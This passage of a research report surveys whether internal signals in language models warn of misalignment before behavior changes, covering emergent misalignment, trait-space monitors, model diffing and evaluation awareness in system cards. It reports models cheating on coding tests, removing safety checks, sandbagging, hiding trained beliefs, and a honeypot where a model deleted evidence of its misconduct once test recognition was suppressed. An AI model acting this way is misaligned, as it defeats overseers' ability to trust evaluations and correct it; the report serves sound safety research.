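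A small behavioral test can also make an internal signal appear to shift before behavior when it didn't. Suppose the rate of harmful answers reaches 1% at step 10 and then doubles every 10 steps, and an internal signal rises at exactly step 10. A tester reads 50 answers at each checkpoint and raises the alarm at the first harmful one. At step 10, the sample contains no harmful answers with probability 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so the alarm can come later than the internal signal even though the behavior had already changed.

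| Step | True rate | Chance of no harmful answer among 50 | Chance that the test has found nothing so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 61% | 61% |
| 20 | 2% | 36% | 22% |
| 30 | 4% | 13% | 3% |
| 40 | 8% | 1.5% | 0.04% |

The internal signal would seem to change at least 10 steps before the behavior in 61% of runs and at least 20 steps before it in 22%, even though the two changed together. With 300 answers per checkpoint, the test would miss a behavior that occurs in 1% of answers only about 5% of the time. Measuring activations every 5 steps and behavior every 25 would also create a false lead.

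An internal signal that detects changes better than a small behavioral test can still be useful if measuring it takes less work than generating and grading thousands of answers. But it would not show that the internals changed first.

Early detection also differs from prediction, which is working out before training whether a shift will happen, and from explanation, which is finding what causes the finished model's behavior. An explanation may suggest what to monitor, but a direction that causes harmful answers at the end of training may have appeared before, alongside or after those answers.

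### Emergent misalignment

Most of the evidence comes from studies of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broad harmful behavior. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, and the model began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues got the same effect by training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. After training on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

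Reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers also made the reasoning model o3-mini misaligned. A reward is one number per answer, so it carries far less information than a written example. Wang and colleagues think this suggests that broad misalignment is easy to train into a model, perhaps because the model already has a representation of it.

### The toxic persona latent

To look for that representation, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on GPT-4o's activations from pre-training text. They applied the same SAE to the model before and after fine-tuning, so they didn't have to match latents between two SAEs. This works only if fine-tuning leaves most directions unchanged, which is more likely after a short training run.

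Wang and colleagues measured how much each latent's average activity rose on 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers. They steered GPT-4o with the 1,000 latents whose activity rose most and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly. The strongest was latent #10, which had the tenth-largest increase. In pre-training text, it is most active on speech by morally questionable characters. In chats, it is most active on attempts to make a model play a character that ignores its rules. They call it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its decoder vector made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better.

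This suggests how narrow training can have broad effects. A model learns many characters from its pre-training text, and a malicious one is more likely than a helpful one to give bad car advice. Making the malicious character more active therefore lowers the training loss on bad car advice, but it also makes that character's other habits more likely to appear. Consistent with this explanation, the misaligned versions of o3-mini sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in their written reasoning.

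In the main experiments, the change in latent #10's activation separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones. To see how little bad data would change its activation, Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples with different shares of bad ones. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. But the latent was already substantially more active with 5% bad data, when the misalignment score was still zero.

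This result compares finished models trained on different data, not checkpoints from one run. It shows that the latent responds to a smaller amount of bad data than the behavioral test does, but not that the latent changes earlier in training. To test whether the latent could give an early warning, researchers would have to follow one run and record when the latent and the behavior each passed a threshold.

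The zero also depends on the size of the test. If the behavior occurs in 1% of answers, a test with one answer to each of the 44 prompts has a 64% chance of missing it. With ten answers to each prompt, that chance falls to about 1%, if the answers are independent. Even a very large sample can't reveal a behavior that none of the 44 prompts brings out.

The model trained on 5% bad data may really have been harmless. In that case, an alarm based on latent #10 would have been a false alarm. A developer might still want that alarm, since it would reveal bad examples in the training data, but it wouldn't show that the model was about to become misaligned.

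A second experiment gives better support for early warning. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on solutions that cheated on coding tests, for example by changing or skipping them. The model scored 0% for misalignment on the 44 prompts, yet latent #10 was more active than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests showed that the cheating model more often gave confident answers to questions that required tools it lacked, removed safety checks to complete a task, and invented facts about events after its training. The latent's activity was therefore a sign of a real problem that the main test missed. But the bad behavior was already there, so a better behavioral test could have found it at the same time.

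Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they already knew what behavior to look for and had prompts that reliably produced it. They partly removed this advantage by ranking latents on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona latent and three latents for sarcastic characters still ranked in the top 100. A reviewer who read descriptions of those 100 might have noticed them, but could not have confirmed by steering which ones mattered without a behavior to test. Wang and colleagues leave to future research whether the method can find misalignment before it shows in behavior.

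Other work has found similar latents, as well as some that become less active with misalignment. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight models before and after misalignment training. Latents for deception, manipulation and sarcasm became more active, while latents related to safety and to being an assistant became less active. Steering with single latents made up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, an "assistant persona" latent had the largest drop in activity, and restoring it brought misaligned models below 1% misalignment. A monitor that tracks only increases in latent activity would miss these drops. Both studies analyzed finished models, so they don't show whether the latents changed before behavior did.

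### Trait-space monitoring

*Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of timing. It builds on persona vectors, which are difference-of-means directions for character traits. Chen, Arditi and colleagues used these vectors in 2025 to monitor, predict and reduce personality shifts during fine-tuning. Nghiem and colleagues use seven directions instead of one: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

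The method works as follows:

1. Before fine-tuning, give the model five system prompts that encourage a trait and five that discourage it, each with the same 30 questions. Subtract the average activation under the discouraging prompts from the average under the encouraging ones, and rescale the result to length 1. Call this direction d.
2. Every 10 training steps, run the model on 115 prompts that don't mention the traits, and average the activations at the last token of each prompt. Call the average at checkpoint k h̄ₖ.
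3. For each of the seven traits, compute how far the model has moved along its direction since the start:

   Δsₖ = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

4. Divide the seven numbers by the length of h̄₀, so that models with large activations don't seem to have moved further.
5. Use the seven numbers to estimate what share of the model's answers would be misaligned on Betley and colleagues' questions. Raise the alarm if the estimate is above 6%.

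The estimate in step 5 comes from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Nghiem and colleagues trained one for each of four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B), using checkpoints with measured misalignment rates from runs on four datasets. They then tested the monitors on 468 checkpoints from runs on three other datasets. Of these, 217 had misalignment rates above 6% and counted as dangerous.

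The table compares the seven-trait monitor with monitors that used other information.

| Information used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Main axis of movement in the trait space | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Size of the change in average activation | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| SAE trained on the original model | 31.8% | 19.9% |
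| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The persona vector caught nearly as many dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. The comparison depends partly on the kind of regression. With a simple linear regression, the seven-trait monitor missed 16.6% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 21.1% of safe ones. The choice of traits also mattered, since seven directions for unrelated properties, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints even with a random forest.

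Despite this accuracy, the monitor usually gave no early warning. Across 24 runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the misalignment rate passed 6% in four. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 and afterward in four. The median lead was zero and the mean was 0.4 training steps. The lead varied by model and dataset. On risky financial advice, the mean lead was 10 steps for Llama and 3.3 for Qwen, but zero for Mistral and Gemma. Nghiem and colleagues conclude that the monitor is mainly a low-compute way to decide which checkpoints need a full behavioral test.

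The error measure partly hides any lead the monitor has over behavior. All five safe checkpoints that the monitor flagged came from runs that later became dangerous. A developer could call these flags early warnings, but the table lists them as false alarms. By this measure, a monitor with no false alarms cannot have flagged a run before it became dangerous.

The monitor's estimate was also less likely to change before the misalignment rate did, because the random forest learned to estimate the rate at the current checkpoint. Researchers could instead train it to predict the rate 20 steps later. They would then need to compare its predictions with a forecast based only on past rates, since a rate that has risen from 1% to 4% will probably keep rising, and they could predict that without the activations.

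### What the trait-space monitor can and can't distinguish

Fine-tuning shifts activations even when it does no harm, so a monitor must distinguish harmful shifts from harmless ones. In the trait space, most movement followed a single axis, toward less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking. But in Llama and Gemma, training on ordinary school mathematics moved the model in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, though not as far.

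The distance along this axis didn't reliably indicate how misaligned a model's answers would be either. Two Llama runs had moved about equally far, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. The full set of seven numbers could distinguish them.

To check this, Nghiem and colleagues trained one copy of each model on dangerous answers to prompts about extreme sports and another on safe answers to the same prompts. Training on the dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, while training on the safe ones produced at most 0.46%. In Llama, the safe training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the monitor flagged only 0.9% of the safe checkpoints. It missed 6.2% of the dangerous ones.

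The monitor works much less well when the training method or the model changes. Nghiem and colleagues built it on runs that used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. When they updated all the weights instead, the activations moved most of their distance within 10 steps, compared with about 60 under LoRA, and the monitor missed about 22% of dangerous checkpoints. On the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, a random forest trained on data from the smaller models missed every dangerous checkpoint, while one trained on data from the 14B model missed 16.4%.

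The method also needs examples of the danger in advance. The random forests still worked fairly well when their training data contained no harmful advice on medicine, finance or other professional subjects, missing 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. But they missed 68% when Nghiem and colleagues also removed the extreme-sports data, which left few dangerous examples for most of the models.

Even recalibration didn't solve the problem with runs that started from an already misaligned model. The method measures movement away from the starting model, so if a predecessor already has an unwanted disposition, its successor can keep it without any movement for the method to measure.

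### Internal signals that didn't follow behavior

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) question whether emergent misalignment has a stable internal signature. Turner and colleagues had earlier found that a model's LoRA weights turned sharply in a new direction as the model became misaligned. If this happened in every run, a developer could watch for the turn.

To measure it, researchers take the weights v at a training step t and compare the path behind with the path ahead:

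turn = cos(vₜ₋₅ − vₜ, vₜ₊₅ − vₜ)

If the weights move in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1. The formula uses weights from five steps later, so even if a turn were a reliable warning, it would be detected only after a short delay.

Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again, and ran the cycle in the opposite order too. They found a sharp turn at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but it didn't coincide with the rise in misaligned answers. Later phases had many peaks and dips whether the model was getting better or worse. The size of the weight updates didn't reliably track changes in behavior either.

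Rao and colleagues also found that the behavior itself was less stable than it had seemed. At first, about 40 safe examples made the misaligned model behave well again, and further risky advice then had little effect. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again. Response length therefore explained much of the apparent recovery, but not the original misalignment, which they reproduced.

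If safe and harmful training examples differ in length, activations may shift because the model has learned to write shorter answers. A monitor could then distinguish the two kinds of training well without detecting anything about harm. Using the same prompts for both, as Nghiem and colleagues did, helps only if the answers are also similar in length and style.

The results don't refute the trait-space monitor or the toxic persona latent. Rao and colleagues studied the weights and gradients of one model, while the other two studies examined activations. Weights can change direction without much effect on the activations that matter, so a signal may be unreliable in one and reliable in the other. But the failure to replicate the earlier turning point shows that a signal needs to work across several models and training runs before a developer can depend on it.

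### Misalignment from good data

Training examples can all be harmless and still make a model misaligned. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to recommend keeping and sharing data in situations where this is good advice, such as scientific research. The models then gave similar advice about app users' private data, which the researchers call context confusion.

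In four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, training on examples about keeping and sharing research data raised the rate of misaligned answers to privacy questions from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. Training on choosing farm animals by sex raised the rate on questions about fairness between men and women even more, from at most 3.4% to 29.2–51.1%.

To find the cause, they measured how fine-tuning had changed the activation at the last token of each training question, and averaged this change at every layer:

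s = mean(h after training − h before training)

They then added a multiple of s to the original model's activations while it read the test questions. This made the model give misaligned answers much more often than adding a random vector did, so the average shift helps cause the behavior. But Bakman and colleagues could compute the shift only after fine-tuning, so this result is not evidence of an early signal.

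Another part of their explanation could help with prediction. If a layer multiplies its input h by a matrix W, and training changes W to W + ΔW, the layer's output for h changes by ΔWh, so questions with similar activations receive similar changes. In the original models, the training questions' activations were much more similar to those of the test questions than to those of ordinary questions from other datasets. When Bakman and colleagues reduced the similarity between training and test questions during training, misalignment usually fell substantially, though the models also learned the training data somewhat less well.

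A developer can measure this similarity before training starts, and might learn that a new dataset about research data is likely to affect answers about private data. But Bakman and colleagues wrote their test questions to resemble the training questions, so they didn't test whether similarity can identify the vulnerable subjects among everything users might ask about. A developer who already knows the vulnerable subject can fix the problem by adding a few good answers about it to the training data. Adding 50 good answers about privacy to the 1,000 training examples brought misalignment on privacy questions back to its original level.

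### Can one signal cover different kinds of misalignment?

General tests hardly detected context confusion. On the eight questions researchers often use to test for emergent misalignment, none of Bakman and colleagues' models gave misaligned answers more than 2% of the time. A monitor that estimates the result of such a test, like the trait-space monitor, would classify these models as safe even if its estimate were perfect.

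A single internal direction would probably miss some of them too. For each subject, Bakman and colleagues subtracted the average activation on good answers from the average on misaligned ones. The resulting directions were nearly orthogonal, whereas earlier work on emergent misalignment had found cosine similarities above 0.8 between directions from different datasets. So bad medical advice and bad financial advice may activate much the same malicious character, while context confusion about privacy has little in common inside the model with context confusion about gender.

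Emergent misalignment isn't uniform either. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, introduce EMERGE, a benchmark that measures eight behaviors separately:

- abusive content
- hostility toward humans
- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- other dangerous content
- deception
- discrimination
- hallucination
- sycophancy

They fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets and compared each fine-tuned model with its starting model on up to 3,202 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical answers from a model trained on bad medical advice wouldn't count as broad misalignment. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on good answers to the same prompts. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment often differed a lot in which behaviors had changed. For example,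 a rate of 10% could come mainly from deception in one model and from dangerous advice in another.

EMERGE measures behavior, but there are signs of the same variation inside models. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o with the toxic persona latent made it recommend illegal actions more often without making it less accurate, while steering with a latent for sarcasm and satire did reduce its accuracy. Different bad datasets also activated different groups of latents. In the trait-space experiments, the traits most useful for detecting misalignment varied so much between models that their rankings had a median correlation of only 0.04.

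So a developer needs several signals, but each new one adds false alarms. If 20 independent signals each go off at 2% of harmless checkpoints, at least one goes off at 33% of them. The developer can raise the thresholds to reduce false alarms, but every alarm will then go off later, giving less advance warning. EMERGE could help researchers test whether each signal tracks the behavior it is meant to track, and drop the ones that don't.

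### Following features through pre-training

All these experiments start with a trained model. If the successor is trained from scratch, its features form during the run, and researchers need a way to recognize the same feature at many checkpoints. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a crosscoder that treats each checkpoint as a separate model. The length of a latent's decoder vector at a checkpoint indicates how strongly the model has the feature. If the lengths at four successive checkpoints are 0, 0, 0.4 and 1, the feature probably began to form between the second and the third.

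Ge and colleagues studied 32 training checkpoints from two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Some features were present in the random starting weights, but most of the others began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000. Their directions turned sharply around then and more slowly afterward. Features that respond to the previous token mostly appeared between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Features that detect a repeated sequence, and so help continue it, mostly appeared after step 10,000.

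They also linked features to the model's ability to match a verb to its subject. To complete "The teachers near the desk" with "are", the model has to match the verb to "teachers" and ignore "desk". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase such as "near the desk" appeared later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features ruined the model's performance on the task at checkpoints throughout training. The model therefore relies on these features, but this doesn't show that they formed before performance improved.

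At the very start of training, behavior seems to shift before features do. The models' predictions improved rapidly before most of the features had formed. Ge and colleagues found that the models were mainly learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. So a network's output can change a great deal while a crosscoder finds few new features in it.

The timing of a feature is also uncertain. A feature may exist before the crosscoder shows it, because the sparsity penalty can remove a short decoder vector even when the feature is present, as Minder and colleagues found when comparing base and chat models. The last eight checkpoints were also almost 14,000 steps apart, so a feature that shifted ahead of behavior by less than that would go undetected. More checkpoints would give better timing, but the compute needed to train the crosscoder grows in proportion to their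 number.

Ge and colleagues studied grammar, repeated sequences and working out which person a sentence refers to. The Pythia models they used have no assistant training, so they could not track a tendency to refuse or flatter users. Researchers could apply the same method to chat training, using much more closely spaced checkpoints and running a large behavioral test at each one. That would show whether a feature for flattery grows before the model starts to flatter users more.

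## Does internal comparison find what behavioral tests miss?

Comparing two models' internals requires access to both sets of weights, computing time and people to interpret the results. It is worth doing only if it finds changes that simpler tests miss or answers questions they leave open. Barez and colleagues describe determining when safety work requires understanding a model's internals as one of the field's open problems.

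Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic compared the model's internals with those of an earlier checkpoint. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes this comparison as part of the first such audit of a frontier language model that the company knows of. The audit came to focus on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested.

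### Signs that the model recognized tests

Researchers trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They confirmed that it reconstructed other checkpoints' activations about as well, then used it to compare an early checkpoint with the finished model. For each set of test prompts, they averaged each latent's activity over all tokens and ranked the latents by the increase in that average.

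Latents for fake or fictional material rose sharply on four sets of tests for misbehavior. The latent for "fake or suspicious content" had the largest rise on two sets and one of the five largest on the other two. Latents for machine-generated text and for writing about AI safety also rose on some sets. Hardly anything changed on ordinary documents, and the changes on ordinary chat questions mostly concerned formatting.

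One of the four sets consists of "honeypots", invented workplace scenarios that give the model a chance to act badly for its own benefit. For this set, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the model's own remarks about tests can't have caused the rise.

But those remarks had also become more common. Anyone reading the answers could see that the finished model more often described a scenario as a test. The researchers confirmed this with logit diff amplification, which exaggerates the difference between two models' next-token scores:

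amplified score = successor's score + α × (successor's score − predecessor's score)

This gives the successor at α = 0 and the predecessor at α = −1. If Sonnet 4.5 scores the token "test" 2 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 does, the method adds another 2 points at α = 1. This multiplies the token's odds by about 7.4 relative to a token that both models score the same. The amplified model mentioned tests more often than Sonnet 4.5 did, and often earlier in its answer. It also became blunter, and sometimes offered a "reality check" to users who had their facts wrong.

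The SAE comparison mainly contributed a set of directions that researchers could suppress. It revealed no trend that behavioral tests would miss.

### What happened when researchers suppressed the recognition

The researchers chose 14 directions that might represent recognition of a test. Ten were decoder vectors of latents, and four came from subtracting activations on pairs of prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and the same sentence with "real" in place of "fictional". They steered Sonnet 4.5 away from each direction in turn and repeated the tests.

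| Test | Sonnet 4.5 mentions a test | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves | Sonnet 4.5 misbehaves under suppression | Sonnet 4 misbehaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 0% to 9%, depending on the direction | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few percent | Over 40% |

Misbehavior stayed at zero on a third test, about financial crimes. On the honeypots, steering away from ten randomly chosen latents never produced misbehavior, so disturbing the model doesn't by itself explain the increase there.

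In one honeypot, the assistant learns from company emails that a compliance scan is about to expose its misconduct and that it could delete the evidence without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to do this, without mentioning a test. When the researchers suppressed the direction that distinguishes "testing" from "conversation", it deleted the files. This suggests that recognizing a test can affect the model's answer even if it never mentions the test. Anthropic also considers another explanation, that the suppression damaged the model's reasoning.

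In behavioral tests alone, misbehavior on the honeypots fell from 11% in Sonnet 4 to zero in its successor. Under the most effective suppression, however, the successor's rate was nearly as high as Sonnet 4's. In the sabotage test, most of the improvement remained. A score of zero on a test that the model recognizes is therefore weak evidence about its behavior in real use, and how weak depends on the test.

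The rates measured with test recognition suppressed aren't estimates of real use either. The 9% comes from the most effective of 14 directions, at a strength the researchers tuned to make effects visible. They also compared steered Sonnet 4.5 with unsteered Sonnet 4. If Sonnet 4 also behaves better when it recognizes a test, its rate in real use is above 11%, and a fair comparison would suppress recognition in both models.

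Suppression affected an early checkpoint of Sonnet 4.5 more strongly than the finished model, and in some cases the checkpoint misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4. Anthropic takes this as evidence that later training also improved behavior in ways that don't depend on recognizing tests. In longer simulated conversations, suppression mostly made the finished model go along with harmful instructions, but the model did not start pursuing harmful goals of its own. The comparison also found no growing latents for deception or secrecy, though Anthropic warns that this doesn't rule out deception.

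### Later releases

Some behavioral results have also been unusable because the model recognized the tests. Anthropic left full results from three families of extreme scenarios out of the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes its explanation. The model had often identified the scenarios as tests, so Anthropic did not trust its behavior in them to represent what it would do in a real situation.

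Anthropic has continued to compare internals, and reported results in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card under the heading "Unsupervised model diffing". For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, it inspected the latents that had changed most between several checkpoints and found no particularly concerning pattern. Latents for factual accuracy and uncertainty had become more active on honesty tests, and latents for skepticism about supernatural claims had become more active on tests for flattery. Latents for AI in science fiction had become less active on tests for misbehavior.

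When the researchers again suppressed evaluation awareness, one direction made Opus 4.6 cooperate more often with misuse and harmful system prompts, while rates of blackmail, sabotage and flattery stayed near zero. Anthropic suggests that checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse. If so, the model would also make this check in real use, and results with it suppressed would overstate how often the model cooperates there.

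It isn't clear that suppression removes the recognition, either. Researchers took activations at 50 random tokens of each blackmail transcript and gave them to an activation oracle, a language model that describes another model's activations in words. They counted a transcript as "aware" if any of the 50 descriptions mentioned a test. Steering nearly eliminated open mentions of tests, but the share of "aware" transcripts remained fairly high. However, this measure can easily overcount. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test at 2% of tokens, and its errors were independent, it would flag 64% of transcripts from a model with no awareness.

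Anthropic monitored activations on a large scale during reinforcement learning of Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. According to *Section 4b*, hugobowne's notes on the system card, an automated system sampled transcripts and tracked latents for concepts such as deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores answers). *Section 4a*, also by hugobowne, reports that latents for concealment and rule-breaking were often active while the model broke rules, even when its written reasoning gave no sign of this. The misbehavior in those cases was visible, and the activations added information about what accompanied it.

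Researchers can also compare two models by suppressing the same representation in each and measuring how their behavior changes. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, quotes a review of the card that Anthropic requested from Mythos Preview. The review mentions a finding that suppressing evaluation awareness increased deception more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. This comparison needs no crosscoder or stitching map, because researchers can compute the direction for evaluation awareness separately in each model from the same pairs of prompts. But a larger effect could mean either that the successor's good behavior depends more on recognizing tests or just that the direction suppresses evaluation awareness more effectively in that model.

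In its June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models did and that its internals largely distinguish tests from real use. The effects on behavior have so far been modest. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic still underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that most evaluators are models from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

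Most of these comparisons are between checkpoints of one model, so they can miss a difference that was already present at the first checkpoint. OpenAI found the toxic persona latent by comparing GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. That comparison was research on deliberately misaligned models, not a pre-release check.

### Letting a language model read the answers

A developer can also give both models' answers to a third language model and ask what differs. Kempf and colleagues tested such a method:

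1. Collect both models' answers to 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations.
2. For each prompt, ask a language model to list the differences between the two answers.
3. Group similar differences together, and have a language model summarize each group as a hypothesis, such as "the new model gives shorter answers".
4. Assign each hypothesis to the model that showed the behavior more often, and drop groups in which neither model accounts for at least 65% of the differences.

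The rival method in their study runs both models' answers through a separate model, Llama 3.3 70B, and uses an SAE on that model's activations to find latents that are active more often on one model's answers. The study therefore compares two ways of analyzing text, and it doesn't show that reading answers is as good as comparing the two models' internals.

Kempf and colleagues checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. For each pair of answers, a judge model decided which one showed the behavior more strongly, or that neither did. The frequency f is the share of pairs in which the judge saw a difference, and the accuracy a is the share of those in which the difference went the predicted way. Earlier work had used a measure equivalent to

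f × (2a − 1)

This gives the same score of 0.1 to a behavior that appears in 10% of pairs and always in the predicted model, and to one that appears in every pair but in the predicted model only 55% of the time. A developer looking for rare dangerous behavior would care much more about the first, so Kempf and colleagues report the two numbers separately.

| Comparison | Both methods found | Only the language model found | Only the SAE method found |
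|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, trained on risky financial advice | Harmful advice | Much shorter answers (68 tokens instead of 496), invented facts | Promotion of aggressive growth strategies |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to assume a female user | Shorter and more repetitive answers | Invented facts | Patterns in how answers end |
| Two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | More tables and headings in the newer one | Narrative style in the older one | More mathematical notation in the newer one |

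Both methods had an average accuracy above 87% on the two fine-tuned models. On Gemini, the average was 72% for the SAE method and 63% for the language model. Other language models also rated the SAE method's hypotheses on Qwen as slightly more interesting. The language model was better at describing behavior in general terms in all three comparisons. For example, it reported that the newer Gemini organizes information in tables, while the SAE method reported that it uses more vertical bars and hyphens.

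The Gemini result is useful because nobody had planted the differences. Kempf and colleagues confirmed by counting that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. However, most of the findings were dull, with average interest ratings between 1.8 and 2.7 out of 5 in all three comparisons.

Neither method found the assumption about the user's gender, because the prompts rarely brought it out. In a follow-up, Kempf and colleagues found that only 57 of the 1,000 prompts were likely to do so. They collected 200 answers to each of those from both models, and fewer than 7% assumed the user was a woman, with no significant difference between the models. But the assumption appeared when they asked questions such as what to wear to a wedding. A behavioral test can therefore find this trait if someone thinks of the right question.

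### Diff Mining

An answer contains only the tokens that the model happened to choose. At each step, the model also gives a score, or logit, to every token it did not choose. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these scores to find out what fine-tuning has changed:

1. Run both models on 1,000 ordinary texts and record the scores for the next token at the first 30 positions of each.
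2. At each position, subtract the original model's score for every token from the fine-tuned model's.
3. List the 100 tokens whose scores rose most.
4. Count how often each token appears in these lists, and report the 100 most frequent.

Internal comparison can find changes that sampling would miss. For example, fine-tuning might make "cake" a thousand times more likely in texts about other subjects, but still very unlikely. The word would almost never appear in an answer, but its score would clearly rise.

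Kempf and colleagues also used next-token probabilities, but they generated continuations from the positions where two models disagreed most, and found mostly formatting differences. Diff Mining counts increases in a token's probability over many positions, even when the token is improbable, which probably makes it more sensitive to a small but persistent change.

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on models trained on false facts about baking. Mixing ordinary text into the training data had nearly hidden the trace of training from the lens. They varied the amount of ordinary text, up to two documents for each one about baking, and Diff Mining found a higher share of relevant tokens than the lens at every mixture. Its results also helped a GPT-5 agent describe the training more accurately.

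This is strong evidence that activations don't always reveal more than outputs, but it comes from one small model, Qwen3 1.7B, and one set of false facts. Kocher and colleagues also compared Diff Mining with the logit-lens version of the Activation Difference Lens, although Patchscope had worked better in the original study.

A second version of the method separates several subjects. It puts the score increases in a matrix M, with a row for each position in the texts and a column for each token, and approximates M as the product WH of two matrices with no negative entries. Each row of H is a group of tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about both baking and programming, one group contained mostly baking words and another mostly programming words. A third contained fragments in capital letters, like the headings in the training documents.

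Diff Mining also revealed, though nobody was looking for it, that mixing ordinary web text into the training data often raised the scores of pornographic and vulgar tokens. Kocher and colleagues suggest that the web text contains such language, or that further training on it undid some of the suppression from earlier assistant training.

### Auditing games

Auditing games test these tools on a harder problem. Researchers give a model a hidden trait, and auditors try to find it without being told what it is. In one game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models, the networks that score answers during training, prefer. They then trained it to hide these beliefs. One was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. According to Kocher and colleagues, not every team found the hidden objective, even after tens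 of hours of work.

Kocher and colleagues ran Diff Mining on a public copy of this model, based on Llama 3.3 70B. The tokens it found related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. "Chocolate" was among the 100 tokens with the largest increases at 12.5% of positions, compared with about 0.1% for a random token in a vocabulary of 100,000. The tokens also depended on the text used. Multilingual text produced color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and mathematics problems produced "odds", which matched a belief about how to write probabilities.

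These tokens indicate the subject of a belief but not its content. For example, "chocolate" doesn't show that the model might add chocolate to inappropriate recipes. Kocher and colleagues also knew the 52 beliefs when they matched tokens to them, and some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief that answers should reassure users that math is hard. A control would be to count how many of the 52 beliefs seem to match the tokens from an unrelated fine-tuned model.

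The study of the Activation Difference Lens is still the clearest comparison of auditors with and without internal access. The lens's results helped an agent far more than extra prompts did, but the agent without them had only 50 prompts, which is a weak behavioral test. Neither that study nor the one by Kocher and colleagues gave an agent a summary of 1,000 paired answers, which would have been a stronger baseline and still easy to run.

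In another game, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors tried to find models that were sandbagging, which means deliberately performing badly on certain tasks. Two of the five models were sandbagging and three were harmless decoys. Kocher and colleagues report that the auditors classified only one of the five correctly. The decoys are valuable because most of the tests of model diffing in this report used models in which there was something to find.

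### Would diffing have caught the GPT-4o update?

Anthropic's suggestion that its comparison tool might have flagged the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update is hypothetical. Outside researchers can't test it, because OpenAI does not publish GPT-4o's weights.

Anthropic's releases offer some indirect support. As Sonnet 4.5 came to flatter users less during training, latents for factual explanations became more active on a flattery test. If a fall in flattery changes activations noticeably, a rise might too. But the researchers measured this on prompts written to test for flattery, and a developer who had such prompts could have detected the change by reading the model's answers.

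The same results also show that a latent's label can mislead. The latent with the second-largest rise on that test was labeled "helpful, accommodating assistant responses". A reviewer who knew only the label could have concluded that Sonnet 4.5 was becoming more eager to please, when behavioral tests showed the opposite.

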